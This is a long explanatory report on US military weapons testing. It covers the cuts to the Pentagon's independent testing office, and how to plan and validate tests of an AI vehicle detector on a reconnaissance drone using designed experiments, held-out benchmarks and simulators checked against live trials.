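Much of this testimony comes from the office's remaining staff, who have an interest in a larger office. The figures for posts and programmes come from records and are more reliable. The audit found a greater risk that weapons would reach troops with undocumented faults, but no confirmed case of this happening. One year is a short time to find such a case, because a fault that nobody tests for may not appear until soldiers use the weapon heavily.

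Congress responded in December 2025 by amending the law. The secretary must now request enough money for the director to do the job, and the director has explicit authority to hire federally funded research centres. However, another amendment that month requires the director to ensure that operational testing supports the objectives of the acquisition system. A secretary who wants to move quickly could cite this requirement to oppose a slow test.

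The latest dispute is over publication. According to POGO, the office removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its website on 30 July 2026, but the files themselves were still reachable on 17 August. By the end of August, readers needed a Pentagon access card to open them, Defense News reported in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). An official said adversaries could use AI to build a profile of US weaknesses from the reports. This concern is reasonable for future reports but weaker for old ones, which anyone could download for years and which POGO has now copied to its own site. POGO argues that the removal breaks a law requiring the Pentagon to publish its reports to Congress.

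### Counting the staff and the programmes

Published figures for the cut range from half to four-fifths of the office, mainly because they start from different totals. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that the office had 126 civilian posts but had filled only 106 of them. A defence official told DefenseScoop that 94 people worked there, 82 civilians and 12 military.

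| What the count covers | Before the order | After the cuts | January 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised civilian posts | 126 | 30 | 45 | Military Times, GAO |
| Filled civilian posts | 106 | not given | not given | Breaking Defense |
| Civilian posts in the audit's breakdown by area, added up | 89 | 30 | 45 | GAO |
| Civilian and military staff together | 94 | 45 or 46 | not given | DefenseScoop, Albon |

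Posts fell from 126 to 30, a cut of 76 per cent, but 20 of the 126 were empty. The number of people fell from 94 to 46, a cut of 51 per cent, hence "more than half". The total of 46 counts one senior executive in addition to the 30 civilians, although Hegseth's order can also be read as including the executive in the 30. Greg Zacharias, a former chief scientist of the office, spoke of an 80 per cent cut in manpower. That figure makes sense if it includes the contractors, who numbered between 100 and 200 according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

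The audit's breakdown by area adds up to 89 posts, not 126, perhaps because it omits posts in two directorates that the office abolished. The official's count of 82 civilians may exclude people who worked at the office but were employed by the services, since Hegseth's order sent them back.

The office then recovered a little and had 45 authorised civilian posts in January 2026, a level that Military Times dates to September 2025. This was more than the 30 civilians the order allowed, but only 36 per cent of the original 126. The order also gave a figure of 45 people, but that included 15 military staff.

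The oversight list also shrank, from 265 programmes in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, after holding between 237 and 266 from 2021 to 2024. POGO reports a fall from 251 to 152 because it excludes programmes listed only for live-fire testing.

Some of the 92 programmes that make up the difference no longer needed their own oversight, because they had finished testing or the services had cancelled or merged them. According to DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), the office also combined some entries to reflect how it already worked. But it removed other programmes because it judged that oversight was no longer necessary, and the published totals do not count these separately. Even with the shorter list, the staff's workload grew from about two programmes per authorised civilian post before the cuts to nearly four in January 2026, not counting the loss of contractors.

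Fast-track programmes are the larger gap in oversight for AI. The Pentagon's "middle tier" route lets the services develop and field equipment quickly by skipping some of the usual steps. In February 2026 the office was overseeing 15 of roughly 110 such programmes, although Congress had given it $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of them. Action officers feared that the services could choose this route to avoid operational and live-fire tests.

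### Speed against scrutiny

The Pentagon defends the cuts by arguing that the services already have testers and that a second layer takes time. It said at the time that the change removed duplication and returned the office to the oversight role Congress had intended. Hegseth later put the argument more broadly: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." In other words, soldiers are in danger while they wait years for a perfect drone.

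Some people who value the office accept part of this. Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, called the office useful but burdensome, and thought it might make sense to scale back its scope, which had grown over the years. Zacharias acknowledged that its staff did many jobs not set out in law, such as looking for new testing technology for services that lack the people to do it.

The critics reply that the extra layer keeps the other testers honest. LaPlante described the office as "the hammer", because a service that tests badly knows Congress will read about it. Defence officials told CNN (2025) that with fewer staff and no contractors, some programmes would get no scrutiny. Responsible Statecraft's *Gutting Military Testing Office May Be the Deadliest Move Yet* argues that the department must now rely on biased sources inside and outside the services.

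The motive for the cuts is also disputed. Anonymous sources told Albon that the final trigger for the cuts was the office's decision to oversee Golden Dome, a missile defence project that the administration priced at $175 billion. Hegseth's order does not mention the project. The claim is plausible, but readers cannot identify its sources, and whether the cuts were justified does not depend on it.

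The $300 million saving is about 0.02 per cent of the $1.5 trillion that the Pentagon proposed to spend in 2027, so the case for the cuts rests on speed. It would help to settle the argument to know how long the office's reviews delay a programme and how often they find something that the service's testers did not, but Hegseth's order contains no figure for either. In August 2026 Warren and Representative Donald Norcross complained that the department had still provided no analysis to justify the cuts.

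Henninger partly agrees with each side. At a Senate hearing in July 2025, she promised to press for automation wherever possible, but not at the expense of live testing (Defense One, *More automation—that's what the pick to lead Pentagon weapons testing wants*, 2025). She also agreed to report safety concerns, but would not commit to reviewing every programme that Congress flagged (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, *Nominee to Lead Weapons Testing Office Commits to Exposing the Truth*, 2025). Warren treated this as a weakness, but a director who took instructions from Congress would have less freedom to choose what to test.

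### Whether the office catches what others miss

The most convincing evidence would be a weapon that a service's testers had passed and that then failed in the way the office had predicted. The public record mostly contains weaker evidence, in the form of findings that the buyer had little reason to advertise. For example, the office reported that the Army's new XM7 rifle, with its electronic sight, had a low probability of completing a 72-hour mission without a critical failure. The office later dropped the rifle's operational testing from its list and kept only the live-fire testing. The Army may already have known about the problem, but Congress and the public could read about it because the office reported it.

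In its annual report for fiscal 2025, the office judged the testing adequate in 16 of 26 evaluations, partly adequate in six and inadequate in four. It rated four of the 11 systems whose effectiveness it could assess as effective, compared with 89 of 167 over the previous nine years. Eleven systems are too few to show a trend, since a result at least this low would occur by chance about one time in five. The office also rejected one test plan and one master plan because the programmes lacked the resources to check their simulations properly.

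These figures show that the office was willing to give bad marks. They are weaker evidence about the office after Hegseth's order cut its size, because nearly eight months of that fiscal year had passed by then. They don't show how many of the faults the services already knew about from running the tests and supplying much of the data.

Other cases are mixed. Air & Space Forces Magazine cites the remote viewing system of the KC-46 tanker aircraft, which needed a substantial redesign, as the kind of problem the office should prevent. But the office had existed for decades by then, so the case is better evidence that such faults matter than that the office prevents them. With the F-35, the office reported the faults and the Pentagon continued the programme. It is fair to conclude that the office reliably brought faults into the open, but it is unknown how many of them others would have missed.

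### Evaluators who sell, and evaluators who stand too far away

Hiring a company to run tests avoids the pressures inside an armed service but creates commercial ones. US law addresses the most obvious conflict of interest by barring employees of a contractor that worked on a system from running its operational tests. A contractor that helped to develop the system also generally may not advise on those tests unless officials waive the rule in writing and explain how they will ensure impartiality.

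Less direct conflicts of interest are harder to define in law. A firm that evaluates the drone's detector might also sell software for improving detectors, and the drone's developer would be a likely customer. The firm might do most of its business with the ministry, which wants the drone by spring. A developer that chooses and pays its evaluator can take its next model to a more lenient one. Ownership matters too. One partner in the UK's AI Model Arena, for instance, invests in defence companies. Such conflicts give the army a reason to ask for safeguards, even though they don't prove that any score is wrong.

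The army could choose the evaluator itself, agree the fee before anyone sees a result, and require the evaluator to list its clients and investors. It could also bar the evaluator from selling to the developer for two years. A second laboratory could rerun a tenth of the tests, which costs far less than repeating them all and would make it risky for the evaluator to score too generously.

Non-profit research centres avoid some of these problems because they have no shareholders. DOT&E spent much of its money on two of them, the Institute for Defense Analyses and MITRE, though it also paid CACI, a defence contractor. But a non-profit with one dominant customer is vulnerable because that customer can end the work in a week, as Hegseth's order did.

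An evaluator can also be too far removed from the developer and the army to test well. If it has no link to either, it may receive only a sealed copy of the detector and a one-page description of the mission. It could then give a parked family car the same weight as an armoured vehicle, or never ask how long a scout can watch a screen before missing things. Its report would be written without pressure from either side, but it would be of little use to the platoon. The DOT&E officers who inherited programmes outside their field had a similar problem. They were still legally independent, but they knew too little to use that independence well.

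Official advice in the US now favours bringing testers closer to the programmes they test. In a December 2025 audit, GAO recommended that the Pentagon involve testers when it first plans a purchase, test in repeated short rounds and keep asking users for their views. The department fully accepted seven of the 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one. DOT&E plans to draw on contractors' test data and to reduce, or even eliminate, the separation between contractor, developmental and operational testing.

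For the drone, this would give evaluators hundreds of the developer's flights instead of forty of their own. It would also let the developer influence the evidence, if only by choosing when to fly. The evaluators could use the developer's flights to look for faults but base their verdict on a smaller set they plan themselves, over ground the developer has not seen. The people who give that verdict should not have spent the year helping to repair the detector.

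## Turning a mission into a test plan

Evaluators who plan their own flights have to decide where to fly, what to measure and what result would be good enough. These decisions should follow from the mission, but an army's first description of a mission is often too vague to test, such as "help the scouts watch the road". Planners therefore start by restating the task in terms they can test. They then list the conditions, choose measures, set pass thresholds, decide how to recognise a correct result and pick the test points. They often have to return to an earlier step and revise it.

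### The task and its conditions

A testable task for the reconnaissance drone might require a scout platoon with one drone to report every group of three or more trucks or armoured vehicles that enters a five-kilometre stretch of road in daylight. The company commander would have to receive their number, type and position within five minutes.

The five-minute limit leaves too little time to land the drone and review its recording. Under this wording, a lone armoured vehicle can also pass unreported without counting as a failure. The commander may object to that, and it is better to settle the matter before the flights. The test also has to include the scouts and their radio, because the detector alone cannot deliver a report.

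According to DOT&E's *Design of Experiments*, planners should assemble experts on the subject to name the measures and the factors, which are the conditions likely to affect performance. Each factor has levels, the settings that testers will try. A scout, a drone pilot, a computer-vision engineer and an intelligence officer might agree on this list:

| Condition | Levels in the test | How it could spoil the report |
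|---|---|---|
| Light | High sun, low sun, overcast | Long shadows hide vehicles or resemble them |
| Weather | Dry, light rain | Drops on the lens blur distant vehicles |
| Terrain | Open field, tree line, edge of a village | Branches cover vehicles, and parked cars distract the scouts |
| Decoys and camouflage | None, dummy vehicles, netting over real vehicles | Scouts report a column that isn't there or miss a real one |
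| Radio link | Steady, short interruptions, lost for three minutes | The boxes or the report arrive too late |
| Scouts | Rested, after eight hours on duty | Tired scouts overlook or dismiss boxes |

The test conditions don't include snow or darkness because the mission envelope excludes them. If the platoon expects to fly at dusk anyway, the envelope is wrong and the army should correct it first. Wind isn't included either, because testers can't control it. They record it on each flight instead.

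Planners also decide when to introduce each condition. In an example that accompanies DOT&E's *Design of Experiments*, testers fire a guided weapon at moving ships. They test four levels each of the sun's elevation, the type of target and its angle to the weapon, from developmental testing onwards. Camouflage appears only in demonstrations until the initial operational test, when they vary it systematically. A programme that follows this pattern may not learn how much camouflage matters until changes are expensive. Camouflage netting is cheap, so the drone's testers could try it in the first week.

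### Finding vehicles and informing the commander

Technical measures describe the detector. In the example of forty sorties, it marked 412 of 450 vehicles and drew 63 false boxes. Its recall, the share of vehicles found, was 92 per cent. Its precision, the share of boxes that contained a vehicle, was 412 out of 475, or 87 per cent. Developers often combine the two into an F1 score, which here is 0.89. A detector with 87 per cent recall and 92 per cent precision would have the same F1 score but would miss more vehicles and raise fewer false alarms. The Department of Defense points out that decision-makers usually prefer one model to another even when their F1 scores are equal.

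The mission measure is the share of columns about which the commander gets a correct report within five minutes. Suppose the testers send twenty columns down the road and the drone's detector finds at least nine-tenths of the vehicles in each, enough to pass a technical test of 90 per cent recall. The commander still gets a correct and timely report on only eleven columns. In four cases the radio link drops and the report comes late. In three, the scouts dismiss correct detections because the detector has been marking the same barn as a vehicle all morning. In the other two, the column passes behind trees and the scouts report it again when it reappears.

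Conversely, a detector that finds seven vehicles in ten might serve the platoon well, because a scout who sees seven vehicles marked on a road will look closely and count the rest.

How people react to a system can decide the result in more advanced projects too. The Federation of American Scientists cites a DARPA programme on autonomous air combat in which test pilots could override the AI and often did so too early because they distrusted its unfamiliar tactics.

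Technical measures are still useful for finding the cause of a failure, and they are much cheaper to collect. Planners can derive them from the mission. If a scout needs 20 seconds to check a box and the platoon can spare five minutes of each hour for false alarms, the limit is 15 false boxes an hour. The army can give this figure to the developer, who has no other way of knowing how much time the platoon can spare.

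### Thresholds and correct answers

The army also has to decide how many columns out of a hundred the platoon must report correctly. It could ask how many misses the commander can tolerate. If two scout platoons watch the same road, for example, each can miss more, as long as they don't miss the same columns. The army could also compare the drone with the scouts' present equipment. The Department of Defense warns that a requirement such as "detects targets as well as humans" is ambiguous, since it could mean the best human or the average one, and peak or typical performance. Testers could avoid the ambiguity by having some platoons use the drone and others use binoculars against the same columns.

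A single threshold, like an overall score, can hide poor performance along tree lines. In DOT&E's *Flawed Application of DOE to OT&E* (2013), the office's director argued that checking requirements is only part of a much more important goal, finding out how conditions affect the mission. A commander who knows about the weakness along tree lines can send a foot patrol there.

The threshold for the mission also affects how the developer should tune the detector. Engineers can plot the trade-off between missed vehicles and false boxes as a curve. The Department of Defense cautions that the point where the curve bends most sharply may not be best for the mission, though it looks like a natural compromise. It also allows a shortfall on one requirement if a surplus on another preserves mission success. CNAS likewise favours revising measures as testers learn more. Such changes are sensible between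 rounds of testing, but after a failed round they can also let a weak system pass, so the plan should name the person who may approve them.

The testers then need a rule for what counts as a correct result. For the mission measure, they can compare the commander's map after five minutes with the positions from the vehicles' trackers. For the detector, they have to decide how closely a box must fit a truck, whether one box around two trucks counts once or twice, and how to score a truck that is almost hidden.

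These rules can change a score. The detector missed 38 vehicles, of which 30 stood under trees. If even a careful human could not see 20 of those in the image, the testers might exclude them. Recall would then rise from 92 per cent to 96 per cent (412 out of 430), with no change to the detector. Excluding them is reasonable when comparing detectors, but it would be misleading when testing whether the platoon can watch a forest road, because those vehicles would still pass unnoticed.

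### Designed experiments

The conditions in the table allow 324 combinations, more than any army will fly. A designed experiment is a planned set of tests in which testers deliberately change several factors and measure the effect on the result. A simple example with two factors shows why they change them together. The figures are vehicles found out of 100 in each combination:

| | Open field | Tree line |
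|---|---|---|
| High sun | 95 | 85 |
| Low sun | 90 | 50 |

A team that varies one condition at a time first tests a detector in high sun over an open field, where the detector finds 95 vehicles. In low sun over the same field, it finds 90. In high sun over trees, it finds 85. Low sun seems to reduce the count by 5 and trees by 10, so the team expects about 80 when both occur. The team never flies that combination, so it doesn't learn that the detector would find only 50.

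The missing 30 vehicles result from an interaction, meaning the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. Here, low sun casts tree shadows across the road, which can't happen in an open field. Averages can also hide an interaction. The average loss from low sun is 20 vehicles, which is wrong for both kinds of terrain, since the loss is 5 in the open and 35 along the trees.

*A Brief Introduction to Design of Experiments* (Telford, 2007) describes factorial designs, which are plans that vary many factors at once and are meant to get the most information from the least data. In the example, all 400 vehicles contribute to both the comparison between high and low sun and the comparison between field and trees. The one-at-a-time team uses only 200 vehicles for each comparison.

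With six factors, testers usually fly a selected fraction of the combinations. They then cannot separate some interactions from each other, so they need to decide beforehand which interactions matter. The plan should also state its statistical power, the probability of detecting an effect of a given size, which depends on the number of trials.

DOT&E's *Guidance on the use of DOE in OT&E* (2010) advises planners to start from the effectiveness of the whole mission and to spread the factors across developmental and operational testing. For the drone, stored images could cover light, weather and terrain cheaply, leaving the radio link and tired scouts for the field trial. But if low sun appears only in the stored images and tired scouts only in the field, the tests won't show whether tired scouts do especially badly in low sun.

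Testers also shuffle the order of the flights as far as the sun and the range schedule allow. If they flew all the low-sun sorties in the last week, the scouts would know the road by then, and their experience might cancel out the effect of the light.

### What a test can measure about the law of war

Two principles of the law of war are directly relevant to AI that finds targets. Distinction requires forces to tell combatants from civilians, and military objects from civilian ones. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive relative to the military advantage. Both principles apply to the artillery that fires at targets the drone reports.

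Testers can measure part of distinction. They can count how often the detector labels a family car or a tractor as an armoured vehicle, and check whether this happens more often in rain. They can also time how long a scout takes to notice a wrong label, and check whether the correction reaches the guns in time. An army can set a threshold for each of these measures.

But the legal status of a vehicle may depend on who is using it and for what. Callahan (2025), in *The Practical Role of ‘Test and Evaluation’ in Military AI*, gives the example of a convoy of identical commercial pick-up trucks in a region where both civilians and irregular fighters drive them. Callahan wants the US military to test systems against thousands of such ambiguous scenarios. Testers on a range know which trucks carry fighters because they assigned the roles, but in the field the image may contain nothing that reveals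 this. A detector could also score well by learning the habits of the actors who play fighters, and that score would be a poor guide to its performance elsewhere. For cases like this, it is more useful to measure whether the system signals its uncertainty and leaves the scouts time to find out more.

Proportionality is harder to test because it requires someone to weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage. Callahan proposes giving planning software simulated problems, such as a command post in a building near a school. Testers would check whether the software suggests a smaller munition or another angle of attack, whether it consistently chooses the least harmful effective option, and whether it advises against a strike when the harm would be excessive. The first two checks are feasible if the scenario specifies the effects of each option. The third needs an agreed answer. If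 five military lawyers split three to two over a strike, the test can show only whether the software's answer matches the majority's, which doesn't establish that the answer is correct.

Callahan works for Scale AI, which develops AI tests for the Pentagon and would benefit from more of this work. The company's project with the Center for Strategic and International Studies does support a narrower claim, that testers can detect a bias by changing the country in a scenario and comparing the answers, even if they disagree about which answer is right. In the project's benchmark, language models recommended escalation more readily for the United States or Britain than for China, Russia or India.

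The Federation of American Scientists suggests benchmarks for whether a model follows a particular operation's rules of engagement. Specific rules, such as a ban on firing within a set distance of a clinic, are easier to test. The Department of Defense's policy on autonomous weapons requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and its AI guidebook says that this requirement has to become a testable hypothesis. One hypothesis might be that operators cancel at least 95 of 100 wrongly proposed attacks while also handling radio traffic. A test can show whether operators reach that threshold, but commanders and lawyers still have to decide whether it is appropriate.

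The International Committee of the Red Cross holds that the law places these obligations on the people who plan and carry out attacks, and that those people cannot transfer the obligations to a machine. Callahan also leaves the decision to a human commander, so the disagreement is mostly about how much weight to give a good score on simulated legal problems. Results from such tests are reasonable evidence for the legal review that US policy requires of new weapons, especially when they expose a fault. They are much weaker evidence that the next strike will be lawful, because that depends on facts the scenario's author did not know.

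### Mission benchmarks and held-out data

Flights are expensive, so planners turn as much of the test as possible into a benchmark. The Federation of American Scientists argues that US defence benchmarks should be specific to a region and a mission. For the drone, a set of images of European farm roads would be more useful than a large public collection of vehicle photographs.

The Department of Defense requires the independent test data to represent operations and to draw on existing scenarios, such as those for defence planning. The data should contain familiar cases, new ones and some faulty inputs, and the set should grow over time. The programme appoints a "trusted agent" to help testers develop and maintain the data. The department's AI guidebook notes that representative data can still be inadequate for testing rare events. If one vehicle in 500 is an ambulance, a representative set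 of 1,000 vehicles will contain about two, so the testers should add more ambulances and report the score on them separately.

In July 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US measurement agency, launched a civilian platform, the AI Technology Evaluation, that keeps such data hidden from developers. According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026), data providers submit a task and a dataset that nobody else can access. Developers send in their models, and NIST runs them on the hidden data and publishes the scores with their uncertainty. Participation is voluntary.

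The platform is still small. At launch it had three tests and results from one model. NIST's *AITE Overview* describes the tests, which involve controlling quantum dots (tiny semiconductor devices), checking human genome variants and recognising public safety events in images. The image test, with 3,000 trials, is the closest to the drone's task. Its metric is a detection cost function, a score that assigns penalties to misses and false alarms. An army could use the same kind of score with penalties that reflect its own mission.

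None of the tests is military. NIST plans to have hundreds eventually. It also plans to protect sensitive operational data, but only unclassified data, so classified reconnaissance images would still need a military platform. In its *FAQs*, NIST also warns users not to expect scores on the present tasks to carry over to new data and tasks. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) presents a draft four-stage method for building a customised assessment from an organisation's own objectives.

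Hiding the data prevents developers from training on the test images, but repeated submissions can still make a benchmark's scores misleading. Suppose a developer submits twenty versions of a detector, each of which would find 80 per cent of vehicles in the long run. On a test with 400 vehicles, chance typically moves each score by about two percentage points. If the versions' errors are unrelated, the best of the twenty will typically score about 84 per cent. The developer then advertises that version, although it is no better than the others.

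Developers can also train towards a benchmark without seeing it. If the published description mentions farm roads, they will collect pictures of farm roads, and the detector's score will rise faster than its ability to find a tank in other terrain, such as a meadow. This is harmless if the benchmark closely matches the mission, but it misleads buyers who treat the score as a measure of how well the detector works in general.

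Makers of commercial rankings have responded by hiding more of their test material. EconoTimes reports in *AI Index Update Bases 60% on Private Tests or Held-Out Answers* (2026) that private tests and tests with held-out answers now make up 60 per cent of one widely used index of AI models. This is evidence that the index's makers take the problem seriously, but it doesn't show how much scores on open tests overstate ability. Consistent evaluation practices are also only beginning to emerge, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which concerns language models.

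A test centre can limit the number of submissions, report rounded scores and keep a second set of images for the final decision. It can also replace some of the images every year. If it replaces all of them, it can't tell whether a higher score is due to a better detector or easier images. Keeping a fifth of the old images would let it compare results between years, as long as it has never released them.

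## Simulators and how they are checked against live trials

A simulator calculates new images as the drone moves, so a scout who doubts a detection box can fly closer and look again, as in a real flight. A benchmark of stored images doesn't allow this. A simulator can also repeat a flight exactly and stage scenes that would be dangerous or expensive on a range. DOT&E considers it unfeasible to test every combat scenario live, so it wants simulations that testers continuously check against physical tests.

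*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), a review of 235 studies, describes two ways a simulator can mislead testers. If simulated conditions are easier than real ones, failures stay hidden and testers gain false confidence. If they are harder, the simulator produces false alarms, and engineers spend weeks repairing faults that exist only in simulation.

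### Simulated parts and real parts

In software-in-the-loop testing, the drone's software runs in a simulated world. A program called a renderer draws what the camera would see, such as a road with trucks on it. The detector draws boxes around the trucks it finds, and a model of the aircraft calculates where the drone goes next. A test centre could run thousands of such flights overnight to see how the results vary with height, sun angle and tree cover. But if the software ran on a large server, the centre would not find out that the detector is too slow for the drone's small processor.

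Hardware-in-the-loop testing feeds simulated signals to real equipment. For example, testers could put a drone's processor on a bench and send rendered video into its camera connector. They might find that the processor skips images as it heats up, or that the boxes it draws around objects appear half a second late. The test does not include the real lens, so the effect of raindrops is still a programmer's estimate.

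Live exercises can also contain simulated elements. For example, a drone can fly over a real field while a computer adds vehicles to its video before the video reaches the detector. The wind, the radio link and the scouts are real, and the centre can show the scouts forty armoured vehicles that it does not own. The main weakness is that the added vehicles may lack the blur and shadows of real ones. US testers already combine live aircraft with modelled weapons in real time, and DOT&E wants better ways to insert virtual threats into live tests.

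These labels do not specify which parts are real. *Dream to Fly* (2025), a study of a racing drone that steers by camera, describes its setup as hardware-in-the-loop. The drone really flew, but the camera images came from a simulator and a computer on the ground calculated the commands. The experiment therefore tested the flight dynamics but not how the network copes with a real camera. Lambertenghi and colleagues avoid this confusion by recording six components separately: the scenario, the other road users, perception, localisation, the vehicle's physical response and the control computer.

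Mixing real and simulated parts can also help locate a fault. In *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026), early flights of an AI-controlled interceptor went badly, and the researchers could not tell whether the fault lay in the controller or the perception system. They flew the real aircraft against virtual targets, which removed the need for perception, and the controller could intercept them. One lesson concerned the data rate, which had been 10 to 20 updates a second in earlier flights, although the controller had trained on 40 to 50.

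### Verification, validation and accreditation

The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.61* (2024) applies the terms verification and validation to simulators as well as weapons. To verify the drone's simulator against its specification, engineers might check that the simulated sun is at the correct angle for the date and that a truck seen from 300 metres covers the right number of pixels. Validation measures how accurately the simulator represents the real world for an intended use. Accreditation is the official decision that the simulator is good enough for that use.

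Testers validate a simulator by comparing its predictions with live trials, and the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.102* (2024) requires the simulated and live conditions to match. If a drone flew at 280 metres on an October afternoon over three trucks beside a row of oaks, the simulated flight needs the same height, sun, trucks and trees. Much of the work is recording these conditions during the flight, because testers cannot reconstruct details such as cloud cover a month later.

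Physics can sometimes correct for a mismatch between simulated and real trials. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) compares simulated and real runs of a vehicle that reverses and then spins round to face the other way. The two real runs were slower for safety, peaking at 5.6 metres per second against 12.8 in simulation. The peak angle between the vehicle's heading and its direction of travel still agreed closely, at 87.6 degrees in reality and about 85 in simulation. The turning rates differed, mostly because turning rate rises with speed, so the researchers corrected for speed before comparing them. A vehicle detector's score in July cannot be converted into its score in November in this way, because no comparable formula exists.

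The Department of Defense also forbids testers to validate a simulator with the data used to build it. If engineers adjust the simulated haze until the detector's scores match those from the June flights, the June flights cannot show that the simulator is accurate. The engineers have to write down a prediction for the July flights, fly them, compare the results with the prediction, revise the simulator, and then predict another set of flights.

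A service's operational test agency decides whether to accredit a simulator for operational testing. It must set the criteria, including the acceptable uncertainty, at the start of the process, which makes it harder to lower the standard after a disappointing comparison. The Defense Intelligence Agency has the final say on whether a simulator represents foreign forces accurately.

Accreditation covers one use of a simulator and one part of the mission envelope. An agency might accredit the drone's simulator for estimating the share of vehicles that version three of the detector finds over dry farmland, in daylight, from 100 to 300 metres. A developer could not cite this accreditation to support results in rain or claims about how quickly scouts react.

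When live data are missing, the department allows testers to extrapolate from physical laws or other well-established knowledge if they quantify the uncertainty. Testers can use geometry to calculate how small a truck looks from 350 metres, but they have no established law for predicting how the detector will respond to frost. In some cases the lack of live data rules out accreditation.

Testers may also validate parts of a simulator separately when a full comparison is impractical. They still have to check how the parts work together, because good models of the sun and trees can produce shadows that are too pale when combined. In older guidance, DOT&E considered it more important for the whole simulation to represent the real system adequately than for testers to validate every component.

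### Measuring the discrepancy

A simple measure of the discrepancy in a condition *c* is:

d(c) = s(c) − r(c)

Here s(c) is the percentage of vehicles the detector finds in simulation, and r(c) is the percentage it finds in live flights under the same condition. A positive result means that the simulator is too optimistic. In the following example, the live figures are those from the earlier experiment with sun and trees, with 100 vehicles in each condition:

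| Condition | Simulated (%) | Live (%) | Discrepancy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open field, high sun | 95 | 95 | 0 |
| Open field, low sun | 65 | 90 | −25 |
| Tree line, high sun | 85 | 85 | 0 |
| Tree line, low sun | 75 | 50 | +25 |
| Average | 80 | 80 | 0 |

The average scores are identical, but the simulator is wrong in half the conditions. Perhaps its glare is too strong over open fields and its tree shadows are too faint. Engineers would waste time on a problem in the fields that doesn't exist, while the army might send a platoon to watch a forest road in the late afternoon, expecting to find 75 of every 100 vehicles but finding only 50. Testers can expose the errors by ignoring the sign of each difference before averaging. The mean absolute discrepancy is (0 + 25 + 0 + 25) / 4, or 12.5 points.

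A centre comparing simulated and live scores also has to allow for chance. With 100 live vehicles in one test condition and a live score of 50 per cent, the usual 95 per cent margin is about 10 points either way, so chance is an unlikely explanation for a gap of 25 points. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a gap of 5 points, the centre would need nearly 800 live vehicles in that condition, even if it knew the simulated score exactly. It would need still more if the detector tends to miss whole columns at once. The Institute for Defense Analyses recommends designed experiments to decide which live and simulated data to collect, and formal statistical tests to compare them.

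Even a million simulated flights would only measure the simulated score of 75 per cent very precisely, and the score would still be 25 points too high. The Department of Defense therefore asks for separate estimates of statistical uncertainty and systematic error, because collecting more data reduces only the first.

A simulator can be right about the score in every condition and still be wrong about individual vehicles. Suppose engineers correct the simulated shadows until the detector finds 50 of 100 trucks along the tree line in both simulation and reality. They then recreate each live flight in the simulator and compare the results truck by truck. If the detector finds 25 of the trucks in both versions and misses 25 in both, the results agree for only half the trucks, as they would by chance. This simulator might be adequate for estimating how many trucks the drone will miss in those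 conditions, but it would be a poor guide to why the drone misses them.

### The Joint Simulation Environment

The best-known recent accreditation of a US military simulator is that of the Joint Simulation Environment (JSE) at Patuxent River in Maryland. Human pilots sit in F-35 fighter cockpits connected to a virtual battlespace and fly missions against simulated enemies. The JSE shows how much work a simulator can take before officials will accept its results, though it is not primarily a test of AI.

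The F-35's operational test needed the JSE because open-air ranges lacked the modern threats the aircraft might face. In 2020 DOT&E reported that the simulator was more than three years behind schedule and its validation was unfinished. After further delays, the operational test team proposed in late 2022 that its members join the validation work. They also took over management of the programme, according to AFOTEC, the US Air Force's operational test agency. This sped up accreditation, but it also meant that some testers were helping to deliver the simulator their own test depended on.

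The F-35 programme's executive committee accredited the JSE, "with limitations", on 1 September 2023. The team finished its 64 scored trials by 21 September. Of these, 22 tested defence against cruise missiles, 11 tested defence against aircraft, and 31 combined attacks on aircraft, ground targets and air defences.

DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)* reports that the simulator still had 65 known deficiencies, some of them in its models of the F-35, the battlespace and the threats. The office examined the measures taken to compensate for them and judged the tests would be adequate. The number of deficiencies is a poor guide to their effect, because one wrong radar model could matter more to the outcome of an engagement than twenty errors in the scenery.

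The accreditation did not cover later versions of the aircraft. New F-35 software needs a new aircraft model in the simulator, and each new model needs its own validation. Engineers began integrating the next one in August 2024. DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II*, part of the report published in March 2026, put that model's accreditation in early fiscal 2027 (which began in October 2026), more than two years after integration started. The programme planned to fund only two further aircraft models in the first contract for its current upgrade, but DOT&E wants one for every release of new capabilities. A drone developer who retrains a detector every few months would need a much faster process.

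### Why a realistic picture is not enough

Fidelity is how closely a simulator reproduces what matters about the real system and its surroundings. A picture that looks right may be good enough for a scout learning to use the drone, but the vehicle detector responds to patterns in the pixel values, including some that people do not notice. A rendered truck may have edges that are slightly too clean, or lack the faint speckle that a real camera adds. If the detector relies on those edges, it will find more trucks in the simulator than over a field. A cruder picture with the right contrast and camera noise could test the detector better.

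Lambertenghi and colleagues place a real driving image next to a similar simulated one and mark four visible differences, including the road markings and the vehicle model. They caution that the comparison does not show whether these differences affect the car's behaviour or the result of a test. Only 61 of the 235 studies in their review used more than one kind of measure, such as image similarity and driving behaviour, and even those did not necessarily establish which differences changed a result. Lifelike images are therefore weak evidence that a simulator is suitable for testing a detector.

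Testers learn more by recreating real scenes in the simulator, running the same detector on both versions and comparing the boxes it draws. They can then change one element at a time, for example by placing a rendered truck in front of a real background or adding the measured noise of the drone's camera to the rendered image. If adding the noise lowers the detector's score from 75 per cent to 55 per cent, the lack of noise in the rendered images explains most of the 25-point error along the tree line.

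Training on synthetic data can undermine the comparison. The National Academies committee advised the US Air Force to invest in software that generates such data, because real examples of some situations are scarce. But if the drone's developer trains the detector with the test centre's renderer, the detector may learn to recognise that renderer's trucks. The simulated test images could then be too easy, even if they were not in its training data. The centre should therefore ask which renderer the developer used and, if possible, test with another.

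Like other test results, good agreement between simulation and reality applies only to the version of the detector that was tested. If the detector is retrained, the centre would have to repeat at least some of the live comparisons.

### Gaps in robots and AI-flown aircraft

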